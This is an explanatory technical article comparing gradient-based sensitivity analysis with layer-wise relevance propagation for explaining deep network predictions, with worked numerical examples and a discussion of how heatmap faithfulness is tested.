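# Sensitivity analysis and relevance heatmaps for deep networks: what each assumes and how heatmaps are tested

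## What does a heatmap claim to explain?

A heatmap is a picture of scores, one for each input feature of a neural network, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a document. Each score represents that feature's role in a single prediction. Researchers draw heatmaps because a deep network can correctly label a photograph "rooster" without its user knowing whether the label depended on the bird or the farmyard behind it. Two families of methods compute the scores. Sensitivity analysis scores a feature by how much the output would change if the feature changed. Relevance methods divide the output value among the features. The two families can disagree sharply about the same photograph, largely because they are designed to explain different things.

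### The classifier, its score and its gradient

A trained classifier is a function f(x) that takes a list of numbers x (for an image, the brightness of every pixel in every colour channel) and returns one number for each class. In a deep neural network, layers of units called neurons compute this function. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples. The literature calls heatmap methods post-hoc because they are applied after training and don't change the network.

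The last layer of a network produces a number for each class, called the class score or logit. Many networks then apply a softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one and can be read as probabilities. Heatmap methods commonly start from the score before the softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images that a network would assign to a chosen class. The softmax probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so an explanation of the probability of "rooster" would mix evidence for roosters with evidence against everything else. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies a relevance method to recordings of how people walk, also removes the softmax before computing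 relevance scores.

The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives. Each one is the rate at which the class score changes as a single feature changes and the others are held fixed. Backpropagation computes all of them in one pass from the output to the input. It applies the chain rule, multiplying by the weight at every connection and by the slope of the activation function at every neuron. For a ReLU, that slope is one where the neuron is active and zero otherwise.

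*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines a heatmap as a rule that assigns each pixel a value based on the image, the function f and the pixel's position. The resulting vector of scores is called the attribution, and it can be displayed as an image because it has one entry per pixel. A heatmap is useful only if people can understand the features it scores, as they can with pixels and words but not with the coordinates of a word embedding (the abstract vector a network uses to represent a word).

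A heatmap's scores belong to one prediction, and the features that matter for that prediction can differ from those that matter on average. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) shows this with a toy data set of two features in which one class fills a triangle. Over the whole data set, both features are equally important. Near either of the two sides parallel to the feature axes, however, the classification depends almost entirely on one feature, and both count only along the slanted side and at the corners. Similarly, wheels and a handlebar may distinguish bicycles in photographs on average, as Samek and colleagues remark, but if something hides them in a particular picture and the network still recognises the bicycle, the average explanation is wrong for that picture.

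### Two questions about a car

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes two questions about a network that detects cars. According to the paper, sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", whereas the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?" The squared partial derivatives used in sensitivity analysis add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that image and does not include f(x), the score the network gives the image. Relevance scores are meant to add up to f(x), so each one is a share of that score.

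The pixels a network bases its decision on can be very different from the pixels that would strengthen the decision if changed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The network classifies the image correctly, based on the red comb and wattle. A sensitivity heatmap would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels to reveal the hidden part of the bird would make the image more rooster-like, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

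This argument rests on what would "most probably" happen to the score, which leaves a gap. Painting feathers over flowers is a large change to the image, while a derivative describes only a very small one. High sensitivity at the flowers follows only if the score starts to rise with the first slight change towards feathers. A pair of heatmaps gives the argument some support. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares the two kinds of heatmap on a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity was large across the empty street, where a motorbike-like shape would have raised the score, while the relevance heatmap highlighted only the scooter-like structures actually in the picture.

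### A linear example

The same contrast appears in the model f = 3a + b − 2c, which is small enough to check by hand. For the input a = 0, b = 4, c = 1, the output is 2. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value.

| Feature | Value | Derivative | Squared derivative | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| c | 1 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Sum | | | 14 | 2 |

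Sensitivity analysis ranks a first, and a is absent from the input. As an answer to the question about change this is quite right: raising a from 0 to 1 would lift the output from 2 to 5, more than the same step in either of the other features could do. As an account of why the output is 2, it fails. The output is 2 because b supplied 4 and c took 2 away. Moreover, the derivatives of a linear function are the same everywhere, so sensitivity analysis would return the scores 9, 1 and 4 for every input that one could feed to this model. (In a deep network the gradient does change from image to image, so the failure is less complete.)

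Samek and colleagues give the general form of this example in their 2016 paper and use it to argue that a feature should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is present. Simonyan and colleagues had used the same linear model to motivate the opposite practice, taking the size of a weight to define the importance of the corresponding pixel. Both groups have the algebra right, but they mean different things by importance. No calculation on the model can decide between these meanings; the choice depends on what the user of the heatmap wants to know.

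A fixed total also leaves open how to divide it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, note that the output could be divided in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the example above, a, b and c would then receive 0, 4/3 and 2/3. These scores also sum to 2, but c now appears to have raised the output when it lowered it. Bach and colleagues reject this division as unrealistic for many classification problems, and they require negative scores to stand for evidence against the class.

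Signed scores are useful in practice for identifying evidence against a class. In 2017, Samek and colleagues examined a post that a network trained on newsgroup posts had assigned to the topic of medicine. Sensitivity analysis and the relevance method both highlighted "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". Only the relevance heatmap marked "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against medicine, much like c in the linear example. Sensitivity analysis usually discards signs. In variants that keep them, the sign of a derivative shows whether the score would rise or fall if the feature increased, so it still describes a change in the score.

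### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap that highlights the comb and wattle can be a satisfying explanation of "rooster" even if the model didn't rely on them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. A heatmap can have either property without the other. They regard a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model than others, and this claim can be false even if it looks sensible. In their worst case, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning.

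On their view, human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether a heatmap was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap. They extend the warning to studies that measure whether explanations help people at a task, and they support it with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, although every heatmap was unfaithful by design. The example is extreme, but it shows that an explanation can be useful without being at all faithful.

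Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will diverge on some possible inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They therefore want faithfulness judged by degree, which may vary across models, tasks and regions of the input space. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view along with the two definitions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

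### A heatmap is not an outline of the object

Covering the object and nothing else is a common but poor standard for judging whether a heatmap is plausible. In their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues compare two heatmaps of a handwritten "3", one covering the whole digit and one from a relevance method. The first perfectly separates the digit's pixels from the background, but it does not help explain why the network chose "3" over "8" or "9", since the highlighted pixels alone do not distinguish the three digits. The relevance heatmap marks the horizontal bar in the middle and also the empty space on the left, because the absence of the strokes an "8" would have there is also evidence. When they used the method to explain the score for "9" on such an image, the gap at the upper left counted against that class, because a "9" closes its loop there, and the gap at the lower left counted in its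 favour.

The absent feature in the linear example contributed zero only because the data encoded absence as 0. If we subtract 1 from every value of a, absence becomes −1 and the model becomes f = 3a + b − 2c + 3. The output for the old input is still 2 and the derivatives are unchanged, but the contribution of a is now −3, and the new constant makes up the difference. Multiplying weight by value can therefore give a blank pixel a nonzero score only if blankness is encoded as a value other than zero. Asking what makes an image a "3" always implies a comparison with some state in which nothing is present, and someone has to choose that state.

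Samek and colleagues praise their heatmap of the "3" for reflecting human intuition very well, a quality Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. But they also say that a heatmap represents what the classifier relies on, which may differ from what a person would rely on and may not centre on the object. Context can determine the classifier's decision. What the classifier relies on also depends on its training data. A network that never saw a "3" in training cannot have learned that the gap on the left distinguishes it from an "8".

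Simonyan and colleagues used sensitivity heatmaps to locate objects. Since a heatmap might mark only the most distinctive part of an object rather than its full outline, they used a separate colour-based segmentation procedure to spread the marked area over the rest. They reached an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner. This is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without object positions. It shows that the derivatives carry information about where objects are, but it is weaker evidence about which pixels the network relied on.

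### Where the two families came from

Derivative-based analysis of neural networks is older than deep learning. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, trace it through work of the 1990s by Zurada, Dimopoulos and others, who computed the derivatives of a small network's outputs at every example in a data set, partly to find inputs the network could do without. Researchers in that decade also applied the term "saliency map" to neural networks. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, defined the saliency of an input as the change in training error from removing it. They applied this to networks trained on 64 brain scans of eight people who were making rapid eye movements, and the largest cluster of salient points fell in the visual cortex. Their map describes a model over its whole training set, so it is not a saliency map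 or heatmap in the present sense.

Baehrens and colleagues extended sensitivity analysis to single predictions in 2009, using the gradient of the class probability to explain any one decision by any classifier. Simonyan and colleagues applied the approach to large image classifiers in 2013. Their network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs, and each heatmap took only one backward pass. Researchers still use the term "sensitivity analysis" loosely. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, applies it to heatmap methods in general, including those that divide up the output.

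Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. The method passes the output value backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Montavon and colleagues credit an earlier propagation method for hierarchical networks to Landecker and others, but LRP brought the approach to the deep image classifiers of the day. Bach and colleagues had two objections to derivatives taken at the input itself. The derivative at a point has no direct relationship to the function's value there, and the gradient need not point towards the nearest input at which f(x) = 0. They considered such an input the natural point of comparison because a yes-or-no classifier is most uncertain there. They were familiar with the gradient approach, since Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both the LRP paper and the 2009 paper on gradients.

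Zero is a less obvious point of comparison for a network that chooses among a thousand classes, because the right class only has to score higher than the rest. Samek and colleagues conceded in 2015 that the state of greatest uncertainty in such a network probably corresponds to some positive score.

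## What does sensitivity analysis measure, and what does it assume?

Sensitivity analysis needs no point of comparison, because it uses only the network's behaviour immediately around the given input. If each feature xᵢ of an input x changes by a small amount δᵢ, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new class score as

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · δᵢ

Simonyan and colleagues used this approximation to extend their argument about linear models to deep networks. Near x, the network behaves like a linear model whose weights are the partial derivatives, so they interpreted the size of a derivative the same way as the size of a weight. This interpretation depends on several assumptions, each of which fails for some networks or inputs.

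### The formulas in use

The variants differ in how they turn derivatives into scores. Samek and colleagues (2017) take the absolute value of the derivative, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, while Montavon and colleagues square it. Squaring keeps the same ranking but increases the contrast, since a derivative twice as large gets four times the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, group such methods as "vanilla gradients" and trace the use of squares to earlier work by Gevrey and others.

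A pixel in a colour photograph has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest magnitude. In their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues also used the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the three squares. The two choices can rank pixels differently. A pixel with derivatives 3, 0 and 0 ranks above one with 2, 2 and 2 by largest magnitude (3 against 2), but below it by Euclidean norm (3 against about 3.5).

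The squared scores add up to the squared length of the gradient:

Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = ‖∇f(x)‖²

Suppose the input moves a small distance ε in the direction of the gradient. The class score then rises by about ε‖∇f(x)‖, and feature i contributes the fraction (∂f/∂xᵢ)²/‖∇f(x)‖² of that rise. The scores therefore describe how a small local increase is divided among the features, not the output itself. For example, adding 100 to the linear model f = 3a + b − 2c would raise its output from 2 to 102 but leave the scores at 9, 1 and 4.

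All of these formulas discard the sign of the derivative. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad* why this often improves the heatmap. A ball gives positive derivatives when it is white on a dark background and negative ones when it is dark on a bright background. They found that absolute values gave clearer heatmaps for the varied photographs of ImageNet, but that the sign was informative for MNIST's handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also cap the highest scores at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the heatmap almost black.

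### Derivatives that jump

The chain rule requires every unit of the network to have a usable slope. A unit that outputs only 0 or 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the step, where it has none, so sensitivity analysis cannot pass a useful gradient back through it. A ReLU lacks a derivative only at exactly zero, and software substitutes a fixed value there. The larger problem is that the slope of a ReLU jumps from zero to one when the neuron becomes active, which makes the network's gradient discontinuous even though its output is continuous.

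Montavon and colleagues illustrate the jump in sensitivity scores with the function f = max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute. The squared derivatives are 1 and 0 at (1.01, 1), but 0 and 1 at (1, 1.01). All the importance moves from one feature to the other, even though the inputs are nearly identical and the output is 1.01 in both cases. The same thing happens in trained networks. When they slid a handwritten digit across the image, the class score varied relatively little while the sensitivity scores varied strongly.

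### Saturation

Sensitivity analysis also assumes that the function's behaviour very close to the input shows which features matter. Consider f = min(1, a + b) at a = 1, b = 1. The sum is 2, so the output is capped at 1, and a small change to either feature does not affect it. Both derivatives are zero and the heatmap is blank, even though the output is 1 only because of these two features and would be 0 if both were 0. At a = 0.4, b = 0.4, both derivatives are 1, although the output is only 0.8.

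A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). Multiplying each derivative by its feature's value (gradient × input) does not help, because the product is also zero. Taking a larger step in one feature does not help either, because with b at 1, setting a to 0 still leaves the output at 1. Their effect appears only when both features change together. One response is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

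Softmax probabilities saturate in the same way. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the difference between the class scores is p(1 − p). At p = 0.999 this is about 0.001, so a confident prediction shrinks the derivative of p with respect to every pixel.

### Shattered gradients and SmoothGrad

Where the derivatives are not zero, they may change so quickly from one input to the next that their value at any one input means little. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in networks that take one number and return one number, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradients resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar. With 24 layers, they resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values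 are unrelated.

Balduzzi and colleagues base their explanation on counting paths through the network. A path from the input to the output contributes to the gradient only if every neuron along it is active. They assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that, for any two inputs, a quarter of the neurons are active for both. So only half the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. The share of active paths common to both inputs therefore halves with each layer, and after L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ. For L = 24, that is about one in 17 million.

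The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output through a skip connection. If the network also rescales the values inside each layer, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how strongly the network scales down what each layer adds.

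These results apply to networks with random weights, before training. Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why very deep networks are hard to train, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence about the heatmaps of a trained classifier.

Smilkov and colleagues looked at a trained one, the image classifier Inception v3. They took a photograph, added noise too faint for a person to see, and followed the derivatives of one pixel along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the three colour derivatives changed sharply, even in proportion to the largest derivative anywhere in the image. They concluded that the speckle in sensitivity heatmaps may come from meaningless local fluctuations, and they proposed averaging it away. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random Gaussian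 noise to the image n times and averages the resulting heatmaps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

They recommend a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. When M is the plain gradient, the average approximates the gradient of a blurred version of f, in which each value is the mean of f over nearby inputs. This smooths out the jump in the gradient of max(x₁, x₂). With σ = 0.1, the derivatives at (1.01, 1) become about 0.53 and 0.47, and a small change to the input now changes them only slightly.

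Averaging the derivative over noise barely reduces the saturation problem. At (1, 1), the averaged derivative of min(1, a + b) equals the probability that noise pushes the sum below 1. Even with σ = 0.2, that probability is about 0.0002.

The evidence that SmoothGrad gives better explanations comes from a visual test of plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged its heatmaps more coherent than those of the plain gradient, partly because the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledged that nobody knew the correct heatmaps, that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and that the sharpening might have another cause, such as the effect of noise on different textures. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) later tried to supply the missing theory.

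Averaging also makes the scores slightly less precise as a description of the original point, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. The textbook also specifies that the noisy copies should stay within the valid range of pixel values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad heatmaps to samples that leave this range, for instance those with a pixel darker than black. It measures this part by the probability of drawing an out-of-range value, and reports proportions as high as 12.62%.

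### Does a large derivative mark an important feature?

Samek and colleagues stated the central assumption in 2017, that the most relevant features are those to which the output is most sensitive. Comparing features by their derivatives also assumes that equal steps in different features are comparable. This is reasonable for pixels, but in a medical record, giving weight in kilograms instead of grams would multiply its derivative by 1,000 without changing any predictions.

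Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption on images with a procedure called DiffROAR:

1. Train a classifier and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the derivative of the predicted class's score.
2. Make one copy of the data set that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
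3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images with the same masking.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A positive difference supports the assumption. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative difference means the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful. Without retraining, a network that has seen only whole images might fail on masked ones simply because they are unfamiliar.

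Shah and colleagues applied the procedure to four data sets. They used small fully connected networks for house numbers (SVHN) and clothing (Fashion MNIST), and residual networks for CIFAR-10 and 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They varied k from 5% to 100% and averaged five runs per setting. On SVHN, the ordinary networks passed, with a positive difference at every k below 100%. But across the four data sets, they concluded that the gradients of ordinary networks can grossly violate the assumption.

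Adversarially trained networks satisfied it much more consistently. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image to raise the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. This makes the network's predictions robust to small, deliberate changes to the input.

DiffROAR measures how much information the surviving pixels contain for a new network, but the original network may not have used that information. Shah and colleagues rely on the fact that networks with similar designs tend to learn similar classifiers, and they accept that the test can't be conclusive while nobody knows which features the original network learned. They therefore built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which the informative region is known. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals,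 which is the same for every class.

The gradient highlighted both blocks for ordinary networks but only the digit for adversarially trained ones. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, meaning that the heatmap for one image marks places where the informative feature appears in other images of the data set. They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task, for a network with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width.

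Leakage is a serious failure if the heatmap is supposed to show what identified this digit, but it is less clearly a failure of the derivative. A digit can appear in either block, so the network has to respond to strokes in both places, and its score may well change if faint strokes are added to the uninformative square. The yellow flowers in front of the rooster raised the same issue. Adversarial training gives a cleaner heatmap, but that heatmap describes the retrained network, so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain an ordinary network already in use.

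### Adding a function to every logit

The methods above usually differentiate the logit, not the softmax probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that this choice has a cost. Take any function g(x) and add it to the logit of every class. The softmax probability of class i becomes

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

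because the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. The new network gives the same probabilities for every input. The gradient of each logit, however, has changed from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be anything.

Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits f₁ = a and f₂ = b, and ignores a third input feature, c. The squared derivatives of f₁ are 1 for a, 0 for b and 0 for c. If we add g = 5c to both logits, the probabilities still do not depend on c, but its squared derivative for either class becomes 25, while those of a and b are at most 1. A sensitivity heatmap would therefore show c as the most important feature.

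Relevance methods that start from the logit have the same problem, because the value they divide up now includes g(x). Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

The shift does not affect the gradient of the training loss, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. But this gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, and adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the loss can change the gradient enormously while hardly changing the loss itself.

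Nobody deliberately adds an arbitrary g in ordinary training, and the logit gradients of ordinary networks tend to highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation that treats exp(fᵢ(x)), up to a constant, as a probability density over images of class i. If all classes are equally common, applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives the softmax. On this view, the gradient of a logit points towards images that are more typical of the class according to the implied density. Heatmaps would look sensible to the extent that this density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

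To test the idea, they trained an 18-layer residual network on the CIFAR-100 images in four ways:

| Training | Test accuracy | Recognisable generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density pushed towards the data (score-matching) | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The last column indicates how good the implied density is. It gives the share of images generated by gradient ascent on a class's logit that a separate classifier assigned to the intended class. Heatmap quality followed the same broad pattern. In a test that replaced the lowest-scoring pixels and tracked accuracy, heatmaps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best, and those from the network with the worsened density did worst.

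The result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not confirm it. The gradient penalty improved the generated images more than score-matching did, even though the penalty is not defined in terms of a density, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. They also did not explain why ordinary training should produce a reasonable density.

A further experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret is a bigger problem for sensitivity analysis. They used the gradients of all four networks to find pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary one. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified these pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A heatmap can evidently do well on such a test by reflecting what images of a class generally look like, regardless of the details of the network it is supposed to explain. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners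 to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only with networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

### Behaviour around the input

A derivative also describes how the network responds to images slightly different from the user's, so it is useful only if the network behaves sensibly on them. The same experiments give some reason to doubt that it does. When Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to images, the density implied by the ordinary network's logits was higher for the noisy versions than for the real ones, so by this measure the noisy images were more typical of their class.

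The problem may be worse for an off-manifold input, one unlike the network's training data. In 2015, Samek and colleagues applied a classifier trained on MIT Places photographs to a different collection of scenes, SUN397. Sensitivity heatmaps ranked regions of the SUN397 images worse than a random order did, whereas on new MIT Places photographs they at first did clearly better than random. Samek and colleagues suggest that training had not properly shaped f in the area of input space where the SUN397 images lie, so the slopes there are arbitrary. Their comparison didn't isolate this cause, since the two collections may differ in other ways.

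### When the gradient is the right answer

Many of these failures disappear if the user wants to know which small changes would alter the output. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted the derivatives this way, writing that the largest ones mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The blank heatmap for min(1, a + b) at (1, 1) is then correct, because no small change alters the output there. The jump in max(x₁, x₂) is also correct, since a slight increase in x₁ raises the output at (1.01, 1) but not at (1, 1.01). A sufficiently small step along the gradient raises the score faster than any other step of the same length, and this is a mathematical fact about f that needs no assumption about what the network learned.

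Adversarial attacks can change a prediction by slightly altering a whole image, which shows that small changes in particular directions can matter a great deal. Samek and colleagues see no conflict between this and the poor performance of sensitivity heatmaps in their own tests, because an attack moves all the pixels together in one very particular direction, while their test replaced selected regions with arbitrary values.

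In a ReLU network, the gradient's linear approximation is exact until a neuron switches on or off. Smilkov and colleagues saw derivatives change sharply over input changes too small for a person to see, so the gradient may be accurate only for changes too small to matter to the user. A poor choice of output is easier to correct. To see what would push a photograph from "rooster" towards "hen", the user can take the gradient of the "hen" logit minus the "rooster" logit, which cancels any function added to both.

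## How does relevance propagation divide up a prediction, and what does it assume?

In a linear model, each feature's share of the output is its weight times its value. A deep network's output is also a weighted sum, but its terms come from hidden neurons, not pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) therefore divides the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, and so on down to the input.

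### One pass from output to input

Suppose neuron i feeds neuron j in the next layer. Its contribution zᵢⱼ is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, and zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to neuron j plus the bias. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the input and store every activation.
2. Give the output neuron of the chosen class a relevance equal to its score, f(x).
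3. Divide the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that neuron i receives (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ from neuron j.
4. Add up what each neuron receives from the layer above. The sum is its relevance Rᵢ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer down, until the relevance reaches the input.

A network with two inputs, a = 1 and b = 2, and no biases is small enough to follow by hand:

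h₁ = ReLU(a + b) = 3
h₂ = ReLU(2a − 0.5b) = 1
f = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

The output neuron starts with a relevance of 5. It received 3 from h₁ and 2 from h₂, so h₁ gets a relevance of 3 and h₂ gets 2. The neuron h₁ received 1 from a and 2 from b, so 1 unit of its relevance goes to a and 2 units go to b. The neuron h₂ received 2 from a and −1 from b, which sum to 1. Its relevance is 2, so a gets (2/1) · 2 = 4 and b gets (−1/1) · 2 = −2. In total, a receives 1 + 4 = 5 and b receives 2 − 2 = 0.

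The share of h₂'s relevance assigned to b is negative because b reduced the activation of h₂, which was raising the output. An input that reduces a neuron's activation receives relevance with the opposite sign to the neuron's.

The activation function doesn't affect how a unit's relevance is divided among its inputs. A ReLU passes its relevance on unchanged, and Bach and colleagues point out that the method also works for units without a usable derivative, such as step units, which sensitivity analysis can't handle. They justify dividing relevance according to each input's contribution when the activation function is increasing and equals zero at zero, like the ReLU. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its inputs sum to zero, so each input's share of the sum explains the output less naturally. Units that multiply two signals, as in the gates of some recurrent networks and in attention layers,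 need additional rules.

Relevance propagation needs one forward and one backward pass, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes, so it takes about as much compute as a gradient.

### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

Proportional division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received 10 from one input and −9.9 from another, its total is 0.1, and the two inputs get 100 and −99. These scores still add up to 1, but they would swamp everything else in the heatmap. Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

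Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here sign(zⱼ) is 1 if zⱼ is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. Without this factor, a positive ε could push a negative denominator closer to zero. Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, found that adding a positive ε alone was not always enough. A heatmap of a castle contained patches with scores several orders of magnitude above the rest, but the same code produced a normal heatmap for another photograph.

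The ε term adds stability but absorbs relevance. With ε = 1, the example network assigns about 2.29 to a and about 0.42 to b, so 46% of the output is lost. The neuron h₁, whose contributions sum to 3, passes on three quarters of its relevance, while h₂, whose contributions sum to 1, passes on only half. A larger ε therefore suppresses neurons whose contributions are weak or contradictory.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

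Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts of a contribution. The inputs that raised neuron j share α times its relevance, and the inputs that lowered it share −β times its relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9 passes relevance of 2 and −1 to its inputs instead of 100 and −99.

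Papers differ in how they write the constraint. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1. Samek and colleagues followed them in 2015, with α = 2 and β = −1, but in their 2016 paper they put a minus sign before β and write the same rule as α = 2 and β = 1. Using the 2016 values in the original formula gives positive scores to negative contributions and triples the total. The original version also permits values that the later one excludes, such as α = β = 1/2, which Bach and colleagues mention. Those values would give a positive score to an input that lowers a neuron's activation.

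Setting α = 1 and β = 0 keeps only positive contributions. In the example, h₁ still returns 1 to a and 2 to b, but h₂ now gives its full relevance of 2 to a, so the scores are 3 for a and 2 for b.

With other values of α, the alpha-beta rule preserves the total only at neurons that receive both positive and negative contributions. The output neuron in the example receives only positive ones, so with α = 2 it would pass down 10 units of relevance instead of 5. Neurons with thousands of inputs will rarely have this problem. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) describes an extra step that rescales the scores between layers to preserve their sum.

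### Conservation does not pick the rule

Conservation requires the total relevance to stay the same from one layer to the next. Montavon and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. That law doesn't determine how the current divides among the outgoing wires, which depends on their resistances. Likewise, conservation doesn't determine how relevance divides among the neurons it is passed to. In LRP, that depends on the propagation rule, which someone has to choose.

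The table shows several rules applied to the example network. The gamma rule, which was added later, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance in proportion. Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule, and a very large γ approaches the positive-only rule.

| Rule | Score of a | Score of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 4.33 | 0.67 | 5 |
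| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 2.29 | 0.42 | 2.71 |

Four of the five rules conserve the output exactly, but they differ on whether b contributed at all. Removing the inputs one at a time does not resolve this difference. If b is 0, h₁ falls to 1 and h₂ rises to 2, so the output stays at 5. If a is 0, the output falls to 2. By this measure, b contributes 0, which matches the epsilon rule, and a contributes 3, which matches the positive-only rule.

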